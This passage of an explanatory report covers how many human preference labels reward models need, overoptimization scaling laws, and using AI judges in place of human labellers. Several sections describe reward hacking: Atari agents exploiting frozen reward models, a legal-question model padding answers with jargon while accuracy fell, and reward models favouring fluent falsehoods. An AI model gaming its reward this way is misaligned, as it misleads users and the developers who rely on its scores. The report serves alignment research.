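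To see what this saves, the researchers trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without training them on the votes first. The smallest dataset, *HelpSteer2*, has about 7,000 comparisons. The scores below are the percentages of pairs the models judged correctly, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 labels | 7,000 labels after the votes | 100,000 labels, no votes | 800,000 labels, no votes |
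|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 60.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| Following instructions exactly | 59.2 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| Choices by chatbot users | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Helpfulness as judged by GPT-4 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 79.3 |

Training on the votes and then 7,000 labels did better than training on 100,000 labels alone on four of these five tests. The datasets differ in more than size, so this doesn't show exactly how many labels the votes can replace, and the votes weren't enough to match the results from 800,000 labels on any of the five. The votes added much less when there were 800,000 labels. On code, for instance, they added 1.3 points, compared with 8.6 at 7,000 labels.

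The better reward model also produced a better policy. In Alibaba's internal tests, a 32-billion-parameter model's gains ranged from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 points on code when its reward model had first been trained on the votes.

Pretraining on votes still requires human judgment. It uses 15 million pairs built from votes that Stack Exchange users had already cast without pay. A developer who needs judgments about work that nobody discusses on public forums has no such data.

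### Where more votes didn't help

Wang and colleagues found no such improvement on subjective tests, where the right answer is whatever a group of judges preferred. The preferences came from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies, from *HelpSteer2*'s expert ratings, and from GPT-4. As the models trained on more votes, their errors on these tests soon stopped falling or began to rise.

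The researchers think this is partly because of the tests, since users and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted replies and the reward model had learned to give less weight to both. When they corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests. More votes still didn't help, and they leave the reason as an open question. A simpler reading is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want different things. If so, more votes would make the model better at predicting what the voters prefer, but not what the users prefer.

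### Learning that longer is better

The same experiments show that a reward model starts out using answer length as a shortcut. On Stack Exchange, voters tend to prefer the longer answer. Wang and colleagues split their test pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Its choices depended on length more than the voters' did.

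A reward model trained on few labels can therefore look better than it is. Suppose the longer response wins in 70% of a developer's pairs. A model with the accuracies above would score about 75% overall, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers on summaries. But it would do little better than guessing when the shorter response was preferred, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to pad its responses.

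The reward models relied less on length as they trained on more votes. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter response won rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of votes, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. Larger models also relied less on length. When these reward models picked the best of 256 responses from a chat model, the chosen responses became shorter as the number of training votes grew. So a few thousand labels may be enough to learn the majority pattern, and most of the remaining labels may go into learning its exceptions.

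Reward models also learn shortcuts from their judges. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. In Askell and colleagues' test, the reward models trained on these choices strongly preferred the worse response in three pairs. Each time, the worse response was thorough, well written and subtly false, while the better one admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. The better response said it didn't know and suggested a web search, but the reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270. The total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.

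Anthropic's researchers wrote that false reply, whereas the reward model had been trained to compare only text written by language models, which may be why it scored the reply too highly. A model pretrained on text about elections may well contain the correct number, but its labels had not trained it to score accuracy above a confident tone.

### Does more data stop helping?

In the much-cited *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues increased the number of prompts used to train the policy to more than 200,000 while keeping the reward model the same. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. Asghari and colleagues describe the study as having found insignificant gains even from a substantial increase in preference data, and present their own saving in labels partly as an answer, but Hou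 and colleagues never varied the amount of human preference data.

Adding prompts gives the policy more to train on but adds no human judgments, so the plateau is weak evidence about how many labels are needed, and it may reflect the limits of the reward model. Prompt quality also matters. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected material in the training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

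Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, all marked right or wrong, then had it choose the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. More data helped throughout, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. For example, 20 solutions to each of 11,000 questions should work better than 40 solutions to each of 5,500, although both require 220,000 marks. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spread its labels over many different requests. The marks recorded only whether a solution was correct, so this experiment doesn't show that preference labels behave the same way.

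Hou and colleagues also found that policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better on reasoning tasks than policies trained with a 9-billion-parameter one, but clearly worse on a test of general conversation. They suggest that the larger reward model may fit the noise in human preferences. In the Anthropic results, however, larger reward models predicted people's choices more accurately. Anthropic measured prediction accuracy, while Hou and colleagues measured how well the trained policies performed. A reward model can predict choices well on ordinary pairs and still give misleading scores when a policy trains on them.

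Preference labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about a quarter of the time, and a label carried at most 0.2 bits of information. OpenAI trained and supervised its labellers closely in 2020, and its researchers agreed with them 77% of the time. Anthropic instead checked the quality of the workers' writing, let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for the disagreement.

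On a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on the crowdworkers' labels. Their random errors partly cancelled out, as they had in the summary labels. But the crowdworkers also shared a preference for replies with web links, and the reward model picks up that preference no matter how many of their labels it trains on.

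### The 2018 conjecture

Leike and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that an agent with broad concepts would need less effort to learn what a user wants. Results from language models support this where people largely agree on what is good. Pretraining on votes helped only sufficiently large models, which then learned more from a few thousand labels.

Broad concepts also make it easier for a model to learn the wrong preference from a few labels, because more concepts fit the same choices. Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and a reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Labels that favour the more helpful reply are consistent with a preference for an assistant that complies with every request, including one for help with a bank robbery. Labels that favour the safer reply are consistent with a preference for one that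 refuses everything. The network probably had the concepts it needed to tell these cases apart, but it needed labels of both kinds to learn how to combine them. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both preferences. Larger models coped much better when the mixture was unbalanced, but size helped only when the labels covered both kinds of request.

For matters of taste, the conjecture has little support so far. Pretraining on millions of votes made a reward model much better at spotting errors but no better at predicting which reply a chatbot user would prefer. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can increasingly score mathematics and code by rules, and check facts by looking them up, without a reward model. They consider reward models indispensable mainly for subjective judgments, and expect better ways of collecting labels to improve those judgments more than pretraining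 on further votes would.

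## How many labels does a reward model need before a policy can be trained against it?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons withheld from its training, which shows how well it predicts people's choices between ordinary responses. A policy trained on the reward model's scores soon stops producing ordinary responses, because training makes any high-scoring response more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

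Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's responses correctly but overrates the other 1% so badly that they score above all the rest. About 2% of random pairs contain an overrated response, so the model ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly. But choosing the highest-scoring of ten responses to each prompt selects an overrated one about 10% of the time. With the same reward model and labels, this rises to 63% with 100 responses per prompt and almost 100% with 1,000.

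Training a policy too hard against a reward model leads to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The number of labels a reward model needs therefore depends on how hard a policy will be trained against it.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Overoptimization showed up in the first experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, it led to endless Pong rallies. An untrained player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few winning ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the policy trains.

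A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on a full set of labels could be used to train a new agent without more labels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they froze the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine games and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agents had a good reward model from the first step, they did not do significantly better than the original agents on any game, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

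The frozen models had learned from all 6,800 labels, as many as the successful runs used. During those runs, whenever the agent found a loophole, the judge saw clips of it and marked them down. The new agent probably found other loopholes, which no one marked down. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the feedback. With continuing labels, true performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

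### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive, because they must judge many of the policy's responses for each point on the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one with the higher score. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

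The researchers then optimized a policy against each small reward model, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the one that the small model scores highest is kept. In both cases they tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They measured that movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two policies are to write the same responses. If a policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For best-of-*n* sampling it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to 1.4 nats for ten responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score *R* follows

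$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. Their values depend on the method. In the first formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β.

Gao and colleagues plot α and β but don't list their values, so this example uses invented ones. The two reward models in it both have an α of 1, and β is 0.25 for the weaker model and 0.20 for the better one.

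| Responses per prompt | Distance *d* | True score, weaker reward model | True score, better reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With ten responses per prompt to choose from, the better reward model gains only 0.07 more than the weaker one. With 60,000, it gains 0.50 more, and the weaker model has lost a third of its peak gain. A developer who planned to pick the best of ten would see little reason to pay for the extra labels needed to train the better model.

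The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict new data. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using runs of up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it also fitted later runs of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for good judgment. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, the one the small reward model scored highest was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a response about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

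### Below 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing a policy against them gained little. A model that always predicts 50% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693 per comparison. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 with 2,000 training comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so the models lacked data rather than training time.

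Above this threshold, every model improved with more labels, and larger models generally improved faster. But larger models didn't cross the threshold much earlier, which is surprising if better pretrained networks should need fewer labels. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

The gold model made no labeling errors, so people would probably have to give more than 2,000 labels. If two labelers agreed 73% of the time, the threshold would rise to roughly 5,400 because each label would carry less information.

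More labels also raised the peak true score and reduced the later decline. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the reward model grows, but found no comparably clean rule for the number of labels. They expected two reward models with the same held-out loss to resist optimization equally well, whether size or extra labels had lowered the loss, and found weak evidence for this. Held-out loss may therefore show which of two reward models is safer to train against, but it doesn't show how far a policy can safely be optimized against either one.

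Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance. This evidence covers only two sizes, but it suggests that a developer wouldn't need more labels just because the policy is bigger.

### Errors that more labels fix, and errors they don't

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to two kinds of error. The first is random. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the part of a predicted gain that is real is

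$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

If the noise and the true score have equal variance, a response that the reward model scores 2 points above average has a true score only 1 point above average, on average. If additional labels cut the noise variance to a third, that rises to 1.5 points. Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective but never makes the true score fall, so it can't explain the decline.

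Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike any in the training data. If longer responses were always better among the labeled pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained against it will then write responses so long that this is no longer true. More labels on the original policy's responses won't correct this, because that policy rarely writes responses that long.

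### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it overoptimizes anyway. They trained policies of three sizes on Reddit summaries with this method and two related ones, varying how far each policy could move from its starting point, and had GPT-4 judge the results. As the policies moved further, their win rates rose and then fell, and the reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the curve well. (A plain quadratic in *d* fitted about as well.)

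Policies with the loosest limits did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The remaining labels may still have helped, but each further batch also moved the policy further from its starting point, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from the harm of more training.

The same experiments directly tested whether accuracy is a good guide to policy quality. A policy trained this way implies a score for every response, so the researchers could check how often those scores matched the preferences in the data. Among policies of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship to policy quality. Smaller policies relied more on response length, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline, so they must have exploited other errors too.

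### Fresh labels, ensembles and reweighting

The 2018 Atari results suggest collecting new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues work out what this could gain under their formula. If a policy covers its distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, the final score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

If α is 1, β is 0.4 and *d* is 3, one round gives a true score of 1.7 and four rounds give 3.3. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the calculation, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Fresh labels also don't remove the losses from random noise, which are part of α.

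The label budget also has to cover all four rounds. If a developer splits 8,000 labels into four batches of 2,000 and trains each reward model on one batch, every model performs close to chance. Training each new model on all the labels collected so far avoids this, as Meta did with its weekly batches for Llama 2. Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm takes this approach furthest, updating after every 64 labels.

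Two other remedies need no new labels. One is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and give the policy the lowest of their scores, so that a response gains nothing if only one model overrates it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that such methods can reduce overoptimization. It also cites a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Models trained on the same labels can make the same errors. If the longer response won in nearly every labeled pair, all the models will overrate length, and even the lowest score for a long response will be too high.

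The other remedy is to reweight old comparisons so that responses the current policy is likely to produce count for more. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies this to direct preference training, again with a gold reward model in place of people. That model matched the human choice in only 75.2% of validation pairs. Reweighting can make better use of rare examples, but it can't help with kinds of response that nobody compared.

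### How the budget grows with training

Aouad and colleagues supply the link between labels and distance that the 2022 work lacked. In their theory, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* responses, and a fraction *p* of them is relevant to a new prompt. The best that any policy can do is to find the best of those relevant responses, and the best of *m* random draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln *m*) above the average. Limiting the policy to a divergence of *K* nats imposes a separate cap. Together they bound the true gain at

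$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Below the point where the two terms are equal, the limit on distance holds the policy back. Beyond it, the labels support no further gain, and more training risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing *K* in step with ln(*pM*), so each extra nat of training requires 2.7 times as many labels. Ignoring constants and taking *p* as 1, a policy needs about 1,100 labels to move 7 nats, 22,000 to move 10, and 440,000 to move 13. Going from 7 to 13 nats raises the cap on the true gain by only 36%.

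One experiment tested the dependence on labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest true gain from using each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. With error-free labels, a curve in √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A curve in √*M* explained 80% for the smallest model. When the gold model chose its answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of the labels, the √(ln *M*) curve still explained about 95%. For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln *M* fitted just as well, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly with *M* than that it follows √(ln *M*) exactly.

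Two features of the experiment affect the label counts. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 labels, covered only two prompts, and 600 labels spread over more prompts might have done better. The researchers also used the gold scores to find the peak, which a developer without those scores can't do. They haven't yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

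The theory also assumes that responses are unrelated, so labels on one response give no information about a similar one except through *p*. Pretrained reward models do generalize between similar responses, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. For light training, the theory underestimates how many labels are needed. Picking the best of ten responses moves a policy 1.4 nats, which requires about four labels by the rule above, but Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from 2,000. The two studies suggest that a reward model needs at least a few thousand labels to be of any use, and that the number needed multiplies with each further nat.

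The number of labels needed per nat of divergence depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Training can also go wrong while the divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions against an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose, and the logged divergence was still below 0.01 nats. On a larger test at the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer than before, contained more citations and legal jargon, and were right 43 percentage points less often.

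## Can judgments by AI models replace human labels?

Collecting fresh labels throughout training limits overoptimization, but people have to keep labeling for as long as the policy changes. An AI model can label faster and more cheaply. In AI feedback, a language model called the judge compares two responses, and the reward model trains on its choices as it would on human labels. Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues used AI judges for their labels when they tested ways of choosing comparisons.

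### From written criteria to a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the judge a prompt that describes the task and what makes a response good. The prompt then shows a text and two numbered responses, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1.

Suppose the AI model gives a probability of 0.6 that the first response is better and 0.4 that the second is. These probabilities replace the 1 and 0 of a human choice in the cross-entropy loss. The loss is then lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.6, which happens when it scores the first response ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the second. Labels of 1 and 0 would keep pushing the two scores apart, even if the responses were almost equally good.

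The order of the responses can affect the judge's choice, especially if the judge is a small model. Lee and colleagues therefore query it twice for each pair, with the order reversed, and average the results. If a response gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. In their tests, having the judge explain its reasoning before choosing consistently brought its choices closer to people's. More detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

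### Ten principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic trained its earlier assistants on separate human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the harmlessness comparisons with about ten written principles, called a constitution.

Constitutional AI starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gives it requests that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant is then instructed to criticise its reply under one of a set of written principles and rewrite it. The new reply refuses because hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. This repeats for several rounds with randomly drawn principles, and a pretrained model is then trained on the final rewrites.

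This model then writes two responses to each harmful request, and an AI judge answers a multiple-choice question about which response better fits a principle. The reward model trains on these AI labels for harmlessness, mixed with human labels for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human harm labels. Part of the advantage may come from a change in what crowdworkers were asked to prefer. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and assistants trained on their labels became evasive. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which lowered the older assistants' scores. New human labels collected under these instructions might also have corrected the evasiveness, but rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting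 tens of thousands of labels.

Bai and colleagues also tested judges on 438 pairs of responses that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked. Large language models that reasoned in writing before answering performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the reward models.

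### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Constitutional AI changed both the criteria and the judge. Lee and colleagues at Google isolated the effect of the judge by training one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs. The judge was the largest version of PaLM 2, and the policy and both reward models started from the smallest version. People then evaluated the trained policies' responses.

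On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with AI labels to the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When the two trained policies were compared directly, people showed no significant preference for either. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training with AI labels, 76% after training with human labels, and 64% before either kind of training.

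Anthropic's human labels for dialogue were noisy, so matching them is fairly weak evidence that AI judgments can replace human ones. The summarization result is stronger evidence because its human labels came from OpenAI's closely supervised labellers.

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone. The researchers still used human labels to choose the best prompt for each task, checking the AI judge against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs.

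They also tried removing the reward model. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 50% chance to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the reward is 7.1. This avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes. When the judge was the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time.

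### Judging pictures of a robot

For robots, a vision-language model can judge images of the robot's progress. Some earlier methods instead scored each image by how closely it matched a written description of the task. According to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), such scores are often noisy and depend heavily on how the description is worded.

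*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses comparisons instead. A vision-language model receives two images and a description of the goal, and writes a free-form analysis of how well each image achieves it. A second query turns that analysis into a preference label, and the reward model trains on these labels while the robot practises. The method suits tasks in which a single picture can show progress, because the vision-language model compares still images rather than clips.

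A vision-language model can also rank several images in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward models on such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. For three images with scores *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the probability of ranking them in that order is

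$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}} \times \frac{e^{R_2}}{e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. A ranking of five images can carry up to 6.9 bits of information, while a comparison between two can carry at most one.

The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and the tasks came from Meta-world, the robot arm simulator used to test PEBBLE. Each run collected 728 labels, four in each of 182 rounds. The table gives the average success rate over five runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The oracle, the study's reference method, doesn't use the vision-language model.

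| Labels | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two queries each (*RL-VLM-F*) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings gave no reliable advantage despite their extra information. On the door task, the averages for the AI-labelled methods had standard errors of 13 to 22 percentage points, so a lead of 54% over 39% could easily be chance. Results also varied so much between runs that a single run of either method could be misleading. On the drawer task, with only one ranking of three images per round, the five runs succeeded 0%, 65%, 15%, 85% and 80% of the time. When the researchers split the same kind of rankings into pairs, the five runs succeeded 0%, 95%, 100%, 0% and 80%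 of the time.

No person labelled anything, but the researchers had to arrange the tasks so that progress was visible to the judge. They tried various camera positions, made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view, and avoided tasks in which success changes the picture only slightly. The vision-language models struggled with grasping. Training with a smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy on a task that only required reaching.

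### Human labels as a guide for 26 million pairs

Other projects have people do a small share of the labelling and use their answers to direct or correct an AI judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

In each of eight rounds, people verified some pairs and language models labelled others. A reward model was then trained on the AI labels and tested on the human ones. For every pair the reward model got wrong, the software fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. When the model chose correctly and gave that choice probability *p*, the limit was 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, so a correct choice at 0.9 brought in at most one pair. Language models labelled the new pairs with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

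After these rounds, the software used reward models and AI judges to check the existing labels on the remaining tens of millions of pairs, without people. When people later examined a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the software had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs, at most 2% of the 26 million, went through full human verification. They also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, which comes to only 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At their estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, those annotations would cost between about $8,000 and $80,000. The annotators could consult search engines and language models, and had to follow guidelines that language models had drafted for each pair.

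These few human labels accounted for most of the improvement. In a first-round test, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human verification raised it by 2.3. Over all eight rounds, the score reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. Adding 12 million unfiltered public pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement.

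### Sending the likely mistakes to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to correct the AI judge. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the method subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 2.0, the difference is −0.5, so GPT-4o's label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the other labels and may be wrong.

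The software automatically reverses the most strongly contradicted labels and sends the next group of doubtful pairs to people. In the next round, the reward model trains on the human answers, repeated four times for extra weight, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 161,000 training pairs and on 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human labels for 6% of the Anthropic pairs, about 9,700, raised accuracy on new pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7%, about 6,500, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less, and accuracy stayed at about 75% after five rounds without human labels.

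But the experiment took its answers from stored human labels, which the researchers had corrected, instead of asking people. To correct the labels, they trained a reward model on the complete set and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels. The 9,700 answers therefore drew on all 161,000 original labels. Real people would also have to judge the pairs that were hard for GPT-4o, and would probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary pairs.

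*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates additional pairs without a judge. Its method slightly alters a language model's internal representations of the responses in labelled pairs and assumes that the same response would still win. This generated pairs 18 times faster than methods that write new text, and the resulting reward models did better. Like SURF's cropped robot clips, these synthetic pairs add no new information about what people want.

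### Where the human judgments went

| Project | Human labels that the method used | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | None on harmlessness; people's comparisons on helpfulness | About ten principles; crowdworkers' evaluations |
| Lee and colleagues | 3,000 to 4,000 per task, to choose the prompt | Written instructions; evaluators' rankings |
| Katkuri and colleagues | None | Task descriptions, camera positions, choice of tasks |
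| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Fewer than 500,000, perhaps about 100,000 | Guidelines for annotators |
| *RLTHF* | About 9,700 for dialogue and 6,500 for summaries | Written criteria; the full sets of stored labels |

The table leaves out the judges' own training. PaLM 2 had already trained on examples of following instructions, and Anthropic's helpful assistant had trained on human comparisons. All the judges had also learned from text that people wrote. Developers can reuse this earlier human work for each new reward model, so they need fewer new labels, but it also partly determined how the judges rate responses before anyone wrote the criteria.

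### Errors that repeat in every label

AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the questions of how closely the two match and how the judge's bias affects training. More labels won't correct a bias that the judge applies consistently, such as overrating long replies, just as they won't correct the crowdworkers' preference for web links.

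The judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the policy, especially if both come from the same model. If both have learned the same false fact, the judge will approve when the policy repeats it. Lee and colleagues showed that a judge no larger than the policy can still improve it, with people preferring the resulting summaries 68% of the time. But they were comparing short summaries, where readers can spot most errors.

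Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues pooled the answers of several language models in the filtering that gained only 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluate their final policies because GPT models had supplied the labels, and AI judges can favour text from their own family of models. This reduces one bias, but the evaluation of AI labels still depends on an AI model's judgment.

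Human labels have shared biases too, as the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers showed. Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of judges on pairs whose labels people had verified with the help of tools. Language models alone matched the verified label on 75% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools matched it on 81% and 76%. Language models guided by similar human-verified examples did best, at 93% and 84%, but those examples came from the same annotation project as the verified labels, which probably raised the scores.

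### How well AI judges do on hard questions

The JudgeBench benchmark gives the judge pairs of responses to difficult questions. One response in each pair is correct, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025. Newer models may do better.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
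| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 63% | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 8 billion parameters | 77% | 76% | 89% | 79% |

GPT-4o, which supplied the first labels in *RLTHF*, did barely better than chance on knowledge and reasoning. Longer reasoning raised o3-mini's score on coding from 83% to 100%, which supports the view that judges improve as models do, but it helped much less with knowledge. A judge can often work out whether a program is correct by going through it step by step, but reasoning can't supply a fact the judge never learned. Tools such as web search may help it find missing facts.

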